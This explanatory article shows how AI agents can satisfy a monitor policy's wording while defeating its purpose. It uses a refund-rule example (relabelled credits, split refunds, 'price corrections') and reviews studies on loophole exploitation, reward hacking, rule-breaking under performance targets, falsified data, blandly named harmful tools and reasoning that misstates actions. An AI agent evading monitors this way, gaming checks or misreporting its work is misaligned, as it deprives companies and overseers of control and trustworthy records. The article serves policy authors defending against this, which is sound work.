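# How AI agents can satisfy the wording of a monitor's policy while defeating its purpose, and how to write and test policies against it

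## What a monitor policy is and where its wording and purpose come apart

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools to complete a task. Companies use agents to answer customers, change bookings, move money and write code. Nobody can watch every action, so companies increasingly put a second AI model, the monitor, between the agent and its tools. The monitor checks each action against a written policy and allows, blocks or flags it. If the policy's wording permits something its author meant to prevent, the agent can do it, and a monitor that applies the wording correctly will allow it.

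### Agents, monitors and policies

The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI's stresses independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic's stresses the model's control over its own steps and use of tools. The EU's AI Act does not define the term either, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). For someone writing a policy, an agent's parts matter more than the label. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists these as a model, the tools it can call, and instructions. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent in this sense, but the same model becomes one if it has a tool that sends money and can decide when to use it. The guide gives refund approval as a typical job for an agent, because refunds involve exceptions and judgement that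 fixed if-then software handles badly.

Many monitors, often called guardian or guardrail models, screen for a fixed list of harms such as violence or hate speech. Such a list does little to protect a business from losing money. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) cite Air Canada, which was held legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake. Standard lists of harms don't cover refunds. They built a monitor that takes a company's own rules as input, and they define a policy as a set of one or more rules. The policies in their test set contain between one and 91 rules, with a median of ten.

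OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) clearly shows how a written policy becomes a verdict. It accompanies a downloadable model that judges content by whatever policy its user supplies. The user writes the policy in four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violations from acceptable content, and a few borderline examples. The model receives the policy with the item to judge and returns a 1 for a violation or a 0 for none, along with the rule number and a short reason if the user asks for them. The user can change the policy by editing the text, without retraining the model. A monitor for agents works the same way, except that it judges actions, such as a call to the refund tool with an order number and an amount. One such monitor now checks the actions of Anthropic's programming agent by default on several subscription plans,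 according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

The monitor has the policy and some record of what the agent is doing. It does not have the discussion that produced the rule or the expensive mistake that prompted it. Cao (2026) makes a related point about agents in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*. Companies wrote many of their policies for human staff, and these policies work in ordinary cases but become ambiguous in unusual ones. An employee facing an unusual case knows how the firm does things or can ask a supervisor, while an agent often has only the text.

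### The refund rule

Take an invented company that sells electronics and household goods online. Its agent handles complaints, with one tool that pays refunds and another that grants goodwill credits, which are sums the company adds to a customer's account as an apology and which the customer can spend or withdraw. The monitor policy reads:

> Refunds above $500 need a manager's approval. Goodwill credits are not refunds.

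The policy is meant to prevent large payouts from leaving the company without a person's consent. The second sentence is also reasonable, because without it a $480 refund with a $30 apology credit might count as a $510 refund and have to wait for a manager. The author was thinking of small credits and set no limit on their size.

A customer returns a laptop and asks for $900. The agent calls the refund tool for that amount, and the monitor blocks the call because refunds above $500 need approval and none is on record. The agent's task is still open, so it calls the other tool and grants a $900 goodwill credit. Only refunds need approval, and a goodwill credit is not a refund, so the monitor allows the call and $900 leaves the company without anyone's consent.

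The letter of a policy is what its words literally permit and forbid. Its purpose, or spirit, is the outcome the author wanted to prevent or secure. Each can permit or forbid a given action, so there are four cases.

| | The purpose permits the action | The purpose forbids the action |
|---|---|---|
| **The letter permits the action** | A $40 refund for a cracked mug. The monitor allows it, rightly. | A $900 goodwill credit in place of a refund for a laptop, with nobody's consent. The monitor allows it. This is the gap. |
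| **The letter forbids the action** | A $700 refund that the company's owner has approved in writing, though no manager has. The monitor blocks it: a false alarm. | A $900 refund that nobody has approved. The monitor blocks it, rightly. |

An action falls in the gap between a policy's wording and its purpose if it complies with the wording but defeats the purpose. A $490 refund issued without approval is not in the gap, even though it is nearly as large as one that needs approval. "Large" has no exact boundary, so the author chose $500, and any clear limit lets through refunds just below it.

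A gap also matters only to the extent that the agent's tools let the agent exploit it. Cao audited the written rules in two customer-service simulations, one for an airline and one for an online shop. The shop's rules contained two ambiguities, but neither affected any task, because the shop's software rejected further changes to an order once the agent had modified it. The airline's software left important eligibility checks to the agent, and ambiguities in the airline's rules affected seven of the 50 tasks. If the company's credit tool refused any amount above $50, the badly drafted second sentence of the refund rule would do much less damage.

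The opposite cell of the table, where the wording forbids what the purpose permits, produces false alarms. These are more a nuisance than a danger, but they lead policy authors to add exceptions, which often create gaps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a list of exceptions for cases in which a blocking rule technically matches but the action is harmless. "Goodwill credits are not refunds" is this kind of exception. It prevents the false alarm over the $30 apology, but it also allows the $900 credit because it has no upper limit.

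Engineers measure the two kinds of error separately. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of unacceptable actions that the monitor lets through. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. These rates are useful to the company only if "acceptable" means acceptable according to the policy's purpose. According to its wording, the monitor that passed the $900 credit made no error. A more capable monitor will overlook an amount or misread an approval less often, but that does not prevent errors that come from correctly applying faulty wording.

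A monitor built on a language model may consider a policy's purpose as well as its text. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) reports a related test with the same four cases. One of its rules bans dogs from a restaurant, and the rule's purpose is to keep noisy pets from disturbing the customers. A man with an unruly dog breaks both text and purpose, and people having a quiet dinner break neither. A blind man with a trained guide dog breaks only the text, and a man with a naughty pet monkey breaks only the purpose. In the study, 115 people and four language models judged whether each person had broken the rule, and both text and purpose affected the answers of the people and of every model.

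The models did not give text and purpose equal weight, however. In a further experiment with yes-or-no answers, Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, found a violation in 89 to 98% of the cases that broke only the text, depending on whether the instructions called for a quick or a considered answer. It found one in 18 to 24% of the cases that broke only the purpose. Gemini 1.5 Pro, of the same generation, was much less literal, finding violations in 54 to 70% of the text-only cases and 46 to 49% of the purpose-only cases. Four newer and smaller models also gave the text more weight on average. The experiment used everyday rules with a stated purpose, whereas the refund rule states none. An author who doesn't specify whether text or purpose decides should therefore expect a monitor to catch some of the cases where the two conflict, and to catch different ones when the company changes models.

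### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is an action in the gap that an agent takes because it serves the agent's task, such as the $900 credit. If the agent instead sends the $900 refund without approval, that is an open violation. The policy's wording forbids the refund and the monitor has everything it needs to block it, so if the payment goes through, the fault is in the monitor rather than the wording.

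Honest mistakes are harder to tell apart from exploits, because the same $900 payment may appear in the log either way. Suppose the agent misreads a note on the file and believes that a manager has already approved the payment. Correcting that belief corrects the behaviour. An exploit need not involve a false belief. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested models that were told to keep as many objects as possible and also to comply with a user, who then asked for "some" of them. Some of the models handed over exactly one, even though they correctly answered, when asked separately, that the user wanted more than one.

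An agent can satisfy a policy's wording and defeat its purpose without hostile intent. Anthropic reported a case in the system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.5. It occurred in the airline section of τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers under written company policies, and the same simulation that Cao audited. The policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings. When customers asked for a change, the model sometimes cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates they wanted, reasoning that this was not a "modification". Nobody had instructed it to look for a way round the policy. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to apparent empathy. When a customer had to travel at a different time after a death in the family, the model wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning. Anthropic's account of its programming agent describes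 a similar category, overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal and is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic calls this hard to catch because the reasoning contains nothing hostile. A policy author who pictures a scheming agent will look for the wrong signs, because the more ordinary case is an agent trying to help an unhappy customer.

The policy's author never considered the remaining case. Suppose the customer with the laptop asks for a different laptop at the same price instead of a refund, so goods worth $900 leave the warehouse. The wording permits this, since an exchange is not a refund, but nobody at the company has considered whether it counts as a large payout that the purpose forbids. Until somebody decides, the exchange has no settled place in the table, and it makes little sense to accuse the agent of defeating the policy's purpose,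 because the company has not yet worked out what that purpose is for exchanges.

A policy's purpose can be disputed. Anthropic treated cancelling and rebooking as a loophole that conflicted with the apparent intent of the airline's policy. Cao classed it as a scope gap, a situation the policy doesn't cover, so an agent could defend either rebooking or refusing from the text. Cao has fairly good evidence that the intent was unsettled. The simulation also allows a second workaround, in which the agent upgrades the passenger to a higher cabin, where changes are allowed, and then changes the flight. When the benchmark's maintainers revised the test, they permitted that route in one task and refused it in another, under the same clause. The refund rule's purpose is known, and the $900 credit clearly defeats it. When a rule's purpose is less settled, an auditor who finds a suspicious payment has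 to ask the rule's author what it was for before calling the payment an exploit.

Lawyers have long known this problem as loopholes, and also as malicious compliance, which means obeying an order strictly in a way that defeats its point. Courts have developed competing theories of how to read a text in such cases. Children use loopholes too. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) gives the example of a mother who tells her daughter that she doesn't want to see anything on the floor, and comes back to find the toys in a heap on the bed. The child didn't want to tidy up but didn't dare refuse, so she followed her mother's words but not their intent.

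With the refund rule, an agent can use that third option in three main ways. Rephrasing means describing or performing the forbidden act in words the policy does not cover, as when the agent pays the customer $900 and calls it a "price adjustment". Task splitting means reaching the forbidden outcome through steps that the policy allows individually, such as three $300 refunds for the same laptop. Category shopping means moving the case into a category that the policy treats more leniently, as the agent did when it booked the $900 as a goodwill credit.

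## Why pressure to succeed leads agents to the gaps

Most of an agent's work doesn't involve a gap in the policy. The refund agent deals mainly with cracked mugs and late parcels, and even a badly worded policy leads to the right verdict on nearly all of them. Gaps start to matter under optimisation pressure, which means that something selects, from all the actions open to the agent, the ones that score best on its goal.

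### What happens when an agent picks its best plan

Suppose an agent has 100 possible plans for handling a complaint, and each would earn a score for how quickly and fully it settles the complaint. Ninety are honest and score between 1 and 5. Eight violate the policy's wording, and the monitor catches all eight. The last two fall in the gap between the policy's wording and its purpose, and each scores 9.

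The gap plans score well because the rule blocks something useful to the agent. Under the refund rule, asking a manager takes time and may end in a refusal. Paying the customer $900 at once settles the complaint faster than waiting for approval, whether or not the rule's wording covers the payment.

The monitor lets 92 plans through, and 2 of them are in the gap. An agent that chose one of the 92 at random would land in the gap about 2% of the time. With the same policy and monitor, the figure rises to about 21% if the agent considers ten of the plans and takes the best, about 75% if it considers half of them, and 100% if it considers them all.

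The company can easily overlook this when it measures the monitor's miss rate. The monitor should block ten plans, judged by the policy's purpose, but it misses two, so its miss rate on a random sample is 20%. Once the agent always sends its best plan, the monitor should block every action it receives but blocks none, so its miss rate is 100%. A miss rate measured on ordinary actions therefore understates the risk from an agent under pressure, and the understatement grows with the number of plans the agent considers.

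Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out the general case for best-of-N selection, a common technique in which a system generates N candidate answers and returns the one that a scoring model rates highest. Rank all possible answers by their score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of the answers at rank u. The expected quality of the returned answer is

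V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The factor N · u^(N−1) is the weight of each rank. When N is 1, all ranks weigh the same and V is the average quality. When N is 64, nearly half of the weight falls on the top 1% of answers. A scoring model can be accurate on average but badly wrong in that top 1%, in which case its average accuracy is a poor guide to the answers the system returns.

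The same formula shows that quality can fall as N grows only if Q turns down somewhere, so that some higher-scoring answers are worse than lower-scoring ones. If Q rises all the way to the top, a larger N only improves the result. In public data with 32 candidate answers per question, Gui and colleagues found that such declines in quality were rare and occurred only in code generation. They also produced one on mathematics problems by showing a scoring model the answers without the question. Correctness then peaked at N = 4 and was about six percentage points lower at N = 256. When the same model could read the question, correctness peaked at N = 64 and showed no statistically clear decline.

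The example with 100 plans assumes that the highest-scoring plans are bad, which often isn't true. This assumption is more plausible for a monitor policy than for scoring models in general, because companies tend to write rules against things that would otherwise be advantageous.

### Pressure in training and pressure within a task

Selection can happen during training or later, while the agent works. In reinforcement learning, developers give the model many tasks, score its attempts and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when the model learns to raise the score without doing what the developers wanted. Within a single task, the parameters stay fixed and the agent selects among plans. It drafts several and keeps the most promising one, or it tries one and switches to another if the first is blocked.

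In the example, search within a task picks a rare gap plan from the list, whereas training changes the list. If gap plans earned high scores during training, they might make up 40 of the 92 uncaught plans that the agent tends to produce, and its first idea would fall in the gap more than 40% of the time. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that training can make an error common even if it was rare in the original model. This doesn't require understanding the scorer's weakness, only keeping whatever scores well. A single round of best-of-N selection can exploit the same weakness without any learning.

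Companies apply a third kind of pressure, often without noticing, when they edit an agent's instructions and keep the version with the best results. A shortcut that gets into the instructions affects every later case. Wahi describes a production system in which one prompt revision raised the share of the system's explanations that an AI judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

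A company that buys its agent has no say in how the developer trained it, and exploits learned in training can carry over. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) covers experiments in which models trained on low-stakes examples of reward hacking found new exploits in new settings. An agent that learned to exploit gaps in programming exercises could do the same when it handles refunds.

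The company has much more control over the pressure within a task, since it decides what the agent must achieve and what counts as finished. Ordinary feedback can be enough pressure. *COBALT* (2026), a study of models that write code over several rounds, fed some incorrect test cases back to the models. The models could change only their own code, not the tests, and even recent models changed their code to fit the incorrect tests in many cases.

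### SocioHack: training a model inside written rules

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested what a model learns when training rewards it for success within a set of written rules. They built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two come from real regulations, such as US drug-patent law and airline contract terms, in which people had found loopholes that later amendments closed. The researchers restored the text from before the amendments and kept the amendments as an answer key. Another 20 systems are synthetic, with planted loopholes. The last 20 retell the synthetic ones in invented worlds, such as a magical academy, so that a model can't rely on what it has read about real institutions.

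The model being trained was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a modestly sized open model. It received the rules, a role, a task and the scoring criteria, but no instruction to look for loopholes. In each round it wrote six plans. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulated the consequences of each plan and calculated its score.

A plan received no reward if it broke any current patch (a rule added to close an earlier exploit). Every other plan received 1 if it beat the best score so far and 0.5 if it didn't, plus a bonus between 0 and 1 for its rank within the round. After each round, the system turned every successful exploit into a new patch and added it to the rules for the next round. A full run had ten rounds, or 60 plans.

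A monitored agent is in a similar position. It gets no reward for violating the policy's wording, and it gets the most reward for the highest-scoring plan that complies with that wording.

Liu and colleagues compared training against three methods that used the same budget of 60 plans but left the model's parameters unchanged. Recall is the share of the removed amendments (or, in the invented systems, the known fixes) for which a method found a matching exploit. Precision is the share of a method's exploits that matched a removed amendment or known fix.

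| Method | Recall, historical | Precision, historical | Recall, synthetic | Recall, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| 60 plans in one batch, with no new patches | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with the growing list of patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search, which combines and varies earlier plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

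Training did best on the historical systems by both measures. One of its plans for the airline rules, where each dollar saved earned a point, matched nine of the ten amendments in the answer key. The plan combined tricks airlines know well, such as booking a cheaper ticket to a city beyond the real destination and getting off early.

On the invented sets, evolutionary search had very slightly better recall than training for the synthetic systems, and a single batch of plans had much better recall for the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains there to the planted loopholes, which leave little to find after the main one. The results without training matter at least as much to a policy author. The untrained model found more than half of the historical loopholes in one batch of 60 plans. Training added 7.5 percentage points, so most of the exploits were already within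 reach of a model that just tried to score well.

However, the model's training did carry over to the invented systems. A model trained only on the historical systems reached a peak recall on the invented ones more than 15 percentage points higher than that of models trained directly on the invented ones.

The researchers then tried several defences. They multiplied the point deductions for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by up to 20. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful exploit but had little effect on overall recall, and even at 20 times the original level the model recovered most of the historical loopholes. This is probably because a plan that stays within the wording triggers few deductions, however large they are. Changing the training method did little better. The most effective change, which made the model's plans less varied, reduced average recall on three of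 the systems from 0.70 to 0.57.

When the researchers asked the model to review the exploits it had found, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. It caught those with an obvious legal or ethical problem but tended to miss those that relied on an ambiguous procedure or on how several rules interact. Similarly, untrained models often refused a blunt request to hack the system and find a loophole, but almost never refused when asked to earn a high score under the same rules.

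In five of the historical systems, the researchers extended training from ten rounds to 100. The patches had some effect, as scores peaked early in most of these systems and the pass rate in the last round was zero in four of the five. But the model kept finding exploits during training, between 12 and 65 distinct ones per system. Many of the later plans adopted the language of the patches and kept the mechanism that the patches were supposed to stop. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the system's patches, which often targeted the visible form of an exploit. The refund rule would have the same problem if its author responded to the $900 credit by capping goodwill credits at $50, because the agent could still pay the customer a $900 "price adjustment".

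SocioHack has clear limits. Its outcomes come from a simulator, and an AI judge decided which exploits matched which amendments. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, although the two original reviewers agreed on only 83. All the models were open and had 30 billion parameters or fewer, and they wrote plans in prose instead of acting through tools. The researchers did not test human review or monitoring after deployment, the two defences a company is most likely to have. Their results are good evidence that rewarding a model for succeeding within the rules can lead it to loopholes, but they don't show how often a commercial agent would get one past a working monitor.

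### Performance targets and broken rules

Few companies train their own agents, but nearly all give them targets. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) measured the effect of a rising target. In one simulation, an agent manages an investment portfolio for 30 periods under a cap on risky holdings. In half of the runs, they raised the target return every ten periods until no permitted trade could reach it. In the other half, the target stayed at its starting level and everything else was the same.

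All eight models stayed within the cap for the first ten periods. After the target moved out of reach, they broke the cap in 87.5% of their trades on average in the next ten periods, and in 84.0% in the last ten. When the target stayed fixed, the rate was 0% throughout. Seven of the eight models went from full compliance to violation rates of at least 90% as soon as the target rose, so a company watching for a gradual increase in violations would have had no warning. The percentages leave out periods in which a model took no action, so they somewhat overstate how often the models broke the cap.

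A second simulation gave a milder result. The agent set wages and could meet its cost target only by paying less than the legal minimum. Five of the eight models did so.

Ling and colleagues also asked the models directly to exceed the cap on risky holdings, and all eight refused every time. When the models had a return target but no such request, two exceeded the cap in more than 90% of cases and two more in over 30%. Across the researchers' full set of tests, however, most models broke more rules when a user asked them to. Still, a company can't infer from an agent's refusals how the agent will behave under a demanding target.

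These were open violations, and a monitor that checked the size of each holding would have blocked them. *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulation by researchers at Sakana AI and KPMG AZSA, gives an example closer to a gap in a policy. AI agents run six firms in a coffee supply chain, including two rival roasters. When the agents were only trying to maximise profit, the roaster under test never traded with its rival. The researchers then gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000 within 30 days, more than any model had reached without a target, and threatened to replace them if they missed it.

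When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra managed both coffee roasters, they sold each other coffee at vastly inflated prices in all three runs. In one run, each bought 30 kilograms from the other at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, and each booked $30,000 in revenue. The simulation's rules permitted the trade, although it made the revenue figure meaningless. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 managed the rival firm under the same target, it rejected such offers in every run.

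Patching the rules reduced the cheating but also changed its form. Under a target for profit instead of revenue, the two GPT-6 Astra roasters again inflated their results in all three runs, because each could keep the overpriced coffee on its books at the price it had paid. After a new accounting rule revalued stock at market prices at the end of the run, the inflated trades fell to one run in three. The roasters now manipulated the market price itself. They stopped selling specialty coffee to shops before the end of the run and sold it to each other at the highest price the new rule would accept. Three runs per condition are too few for precise rates, but the shift resembles what happened in SocioHack's longer runs.

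Evidence that harsher pressure produces more cheating is weaker. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. The models were told to follow the specification, but also that a task counted as accepted when all tests passed. Some versions added a history of failure and criticism, or a threat of shutdown. Across 600 attempts, this pressure appeared to increase cheating, but the effect was not statistically significant after the correction the researchers had committed to in advance.

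Two Claude models never cheated, but the other three cheated in 68% of attempts even when the instructions mentioned neither failure nor shutdown. Adding a history of failure and criticism raised this to 86%, though the researchers had not planned that analysis. The shutdown threat made no difference. These results are compatible with the portfolio simulation, because every version of the tasks had a target that honest work could not reach. The unreachable target seems to matter more than how stern the instructions are.

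The choice of model also matters a great deal. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in 40 workplace scenarios, each with a performance target that conflicted with a legal, ethical or safety rule. The share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and described this as correcting data. Every scenario included a target, so the study can't show how the models would have behaved without one.

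When they reviewed their actions later, seven of the 11 models that had committed violations judged at least 82% of their own violations to be unethical. The model in SocioHack flagged only 37% of its exploits. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but the lower figure makes sense. A plan that complies with every written rule gives a reviewer much less to object to than a falsified laboratory result does. A monitor is also a model reviewing actions, so it may have the same difficulty.

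Pressure does not always lead an agent to break rules if it has another option. In *GAIN* (2026), a test of decisions under imperfect rules, people followed the rule in 71.8% of cases without pressure and in 42 to 52% with it. GPT-5 mostly responded to pressure by referring the case to a human, which it did in 54 to 72% of cases, up from 31.3% without pressure. When offered a personal benefit, people broke rules more often, while the models broke them less often.

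Short additions to the instructions had large effects in two of the experiments. In *CoffeeBench*, adding one sentence that either warned of an outside audit or banned sales without economic substance ended the inflated trades in all three runs under the revenue target. The roasters then pursued revenue by selling coffee below cost, and the firm under test lost money. Ozer and Nti told their agents that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. Seven models then made 280 attempts without cheating.

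That instruction established which demand came first and gave the agent an honest way to finish. The refund agent's instructions could similarly count a complaint as dealt with once a manager has it. But in both experiments the researchers knew which conflict to address because they had created it themselves, while the person who wrote the refund rule would have had to think of the $900 credit in advance.

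## Rephrasing: when the same act goes by another name

Suppose the company now caps credits at $50 because of the $900 goodwill credit. It has also given the agent a third tool, correct_price, for repaying customers the shop has overcharged. A customer returns a $900 laptop and wants the money back. The monitor blocks a $900 refund because no manager has approved it, and the credit tool won't pay more than $50. The agent then calls correct_price for $900 and adds the note "Price correction on a returned order." The rule requires approval for refunds but doesn't mention price corrections, so the monitor allows the call.

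The customer has the $900 and the company has the laptop, just as after a refund. Only the labels are different, and a label can affect the monitor's verdict in three places. The first is the policy's word for the act, "refund". The second is the name of the tool, which its developer probably chose without thinking of the policy. The third is the agent's account of what it is doing, here the note about a returned order.

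The policy exempts goodwill credits by name, but nobody at the company decided to exempt price corrections. They fall outside the rule only because its author wrote "refunds" and listed nothing else.

### Why the word "refund" leaves room

Repaying the full price of a returned laptop is clearly a refund. But if a customer keeps a scratched table and gets $60 back, different employees might call the payment a partial refund, a discount or a price correction, and all of them would be using the words correctly. Most words for business transactions are vague in this way, so there is usually another reasonable term for the same transaction.

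The rule also doesn't specify whether it covers every payment that returns money to a customer or only payments made with the refund tool. *When policies are written by humans*, an essay on machine-supported reading of policy, discusses similar omissions. A job requirement of "five years of experience" normally means at least five, but the text doesn't mark the number as a minimum. Policies also don't always indicate whether a list of criteria is complete. Readers fill in such details from what they know about society.

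In ordinary conversation, listeners also infer much that the speaker doesn't say. *Understanding violations of Gricean maxims in preschoolers and adults* summarises the philosopher Paul Grice's explanation, a principle of cooperation under which speakers should be truthful, relevant and clear, and should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. If someone asks for "some" of your pencils, you infer that they want more than one, because a person who wanted one would have asked for one. Linguists call such an inference an implicature. It isn't part of the literal meaning, so a listener can ignore it without contradicting the request's wording.

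Whoever wrote the refund rule relied on the same cooperation, expecting readers to infer that the rule covers a $900 repayment whatever the form calls it. An agent that benefits from ignoring that inference can follow the rule's exact wording and still pay the customer.

### How people exploit loopholes

Children learn to exploit loopholes early. Bridgers and colleagues surveyed 260 parents about 425 children and found that 60% of the children exploited loopholes in their parents' requests or had done so in the past. On average, the behaviour began at five or six and was most frequent at seven or eight. One child, told "You need to do some reading", used the vagueness of "some" to read a single sentence. Another, told to stop jumping on "that couch", took "that" narrowly and moved to a different couch.

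Loopholes are attractive because they seem likely to bring less trouble than refusal. In a follow-up experiment, 55 adults read short stories in which a child obeyed a parent, refused or found a loophole. On a four-point scale, they expected the loophole to get the child into about two-thirds of a point less trouble than refusal. Twenty children aged four to ten also expected less trouble for the loophole, though the researchers regarded that part as a pilot.

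Bridgers, Qian and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Loopholes* that people expect others to exploit loopholes most when their goals conflict with the other party's and refusing would have bad consequences. A monitored agent is in a similar position, since the monitor blocks open violations. The agent may even have more to gain than the children did, because they still expected some trouble, while a renamed refund brings no penalty if the monitor applies only the policy's wording.

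People don't always treat loopholes leniently. Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023), in *Skirting the Sacred*, found that people judge intentional misunderstandings more harshly when they involve moral violations. A monitor that returns only "allow" or "block" can't express such degrees of disapproval, and one that checks only the wording has no basis for blocking a loophole.

### How language models exploit them

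Murthy et al. (2023), in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*, found that language models struggled to come up with loopholes. Two years later, Choi and colleagues found several models that could exploit them. When asked for "some" objects, Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash typically gave one even when it had 10,000. The price of the objects made no difference, although the researchers had expected models to give more when the objects were cheap.

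A second experiment used rules that combine "and" with "or". In one card game, a player earned 10 points for a card that was a diamond and had a white background or showed the letter H, and 90 points for any other card. Claude 3.7 Sonnet held a black, heart-shaped card with an H on it. This card earns 10 points if the H is enough by itself, but 90 if the card must also be a diamond. The model first worked out that it should get 10 points. It then looked for a valid interpretation that would give it 90, found the second reading and claimed the higher score.

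A model might tend to group the conditions one way whatever the scores, so the researchers also ran each rule with the two scores swapped. On their scale, 50 means a model gained nothing from the ambiguity, and 100 means it always picked the profitable reading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.8, Gemini 2.0 Flash 59.7 and GPT-4o 55.3. When the card left only one possible answer, all three gave it at least 93% of the time, so they could follow the rules. The models also tended to choose the lower rate in a version about tax law, but that result is harder to interpret because many of them believed the government would prefer people to pay less tax.

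Company policies contain sentences like the one in the card game, such as "A refund needs approval if it exceeds $500 and is paid in cash or has no receipt." A $40 refund without a receipt needs approval under one reading but not the other. An agent under pressure to finish could use whichever reading suits each case.

The third experiment used 36 everyday stories, such as one in which a worker is asked to fill a printer with "some paper" and can add a single sheet. People exploit loopholes most with equals and superiors, but the models showed no consistent difference between requests from a boss, a colleague and a subordinate.

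These experiments show that models can find a convenient reading and act on it. They don't show how often a working agent would do so, because the instructions created the conflict by telling the model to keep as many objects as possible or to get the maximum score. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025, and each answered in a single turn without learning how the other party reacted.

### When a harmful tool has a harmless name

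Tool names can change an agent's behaviour even when the agent has been told what the tool does. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models simulated tasks involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and AI systems that copy themselves or gather resources. Each scenario contained a safe tool and a harmful one, and the model was told that either would complete the task. The instructions named the harmful tool and described the damage it would do.

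The researchers rigged the safe tool to always return an error, then sent the model up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about things like deadlines or lost revenue. The model could keep trying the safe tool, give up, or use the harmful one. In a second set of runs, the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name. For example, `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access` became `enable_direct_log_access_mode`. The tool's function and the warnings about its consequences stayed the same.

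| Model | Used the harmful tool under its harmful name | Used it under a harmless name |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Average of all 12 models | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The four models that used the harmful tool least under its original name increased their use the most when it was given a blander one. This is partly because a model that already uses the tool in 78% of scenarios has little room to get worse. But it also means that good behaviour with plainly named tools is weak evidence of good behaviour with blandly named ones. Similarly, in SocioHack, models refused a blunt request to find loopholes but almost never refused a neutrally worded task that led to them.

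When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, the models said no in more than 99% of cases on average, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the results.

The percentages in *PropensityBench* don't carry over to monitors. It measured agents choosing tools, whereas a monitor judges an agent's choice and is under no pressure to finish the task. The safe route also failed every time, which would be unusual in a real company. The underlying weakness might carry over, because a monitor is also a language model and often sees little more of an action than the tool's name and a few values. For example, "correct_price, order 4417, $900" looks like bookkeeping, but the same call would look like a payout if the tool were named send_money_to_customer.

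### When the agent's account doesn't match its action

The agent controls its own note more directly than any other label, and the note can mislead even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. The airline agent openly explained why it treated cancelling and rebooking as different from modifying a booking, and a monitor that accepted the distinction would have allowed the change.

An agent's account can also plainly contradict its action. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained models with a reward for exceeding a word limit stated in the request. The models' reasoning still dealt mainly with staying within the limit, but their answers could be three times as long as it allowed. The researchers produced this mismatch on purpose, so the result doesn't show how common such mismatches are. Still, a monitor can't treat an agent's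 statement that it is keeping to a limit as evidence that it has done so. The monitor has to count the words to check a word limit, and look at the payment to check the refund rule.

A company can withhold the agent's prose from the monitor, but the monitor still has the tool's name and the policy's word for the act.

### Describing the act by its effects

A policy author can check for this problem by describing the action without the policy's key terms, the tool's name or the agent's reasons. The new description states who gains what, what changes and whether anyone can undo it. The author then checks whether it gets a different verdict from the original description.

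For the laptop, the description might read: "The company sends $900 to a customer who has returned a $900 laptop. No manager has agreed. The company can't take the money back once the customer has withdrawn it." The author wanted to prevent exactly this, but the monitor allowed it because it was labeled a price correction.

| | Recorded as a refund | Recorded as a price correction |
|---|---|---|
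| Who gains what | The customer gets $900 and the company gets the laptop. | The same. |
| What changes | The books show a sale and a return. | The books show a laptop sold for $0. |
| Can anyone undo it? | Only if the customer returns the money. | The same, but the company is less likely to notice. |
| Monitor's verdict | Blocked without approval. | Allowed. |

Besides evading approval, the new label leaves the company with a false record of the sale, which makes the payment harder for an auditor to find. An author who looked only at the money would miss the false record, so the description has to include what changes as well as who gains.

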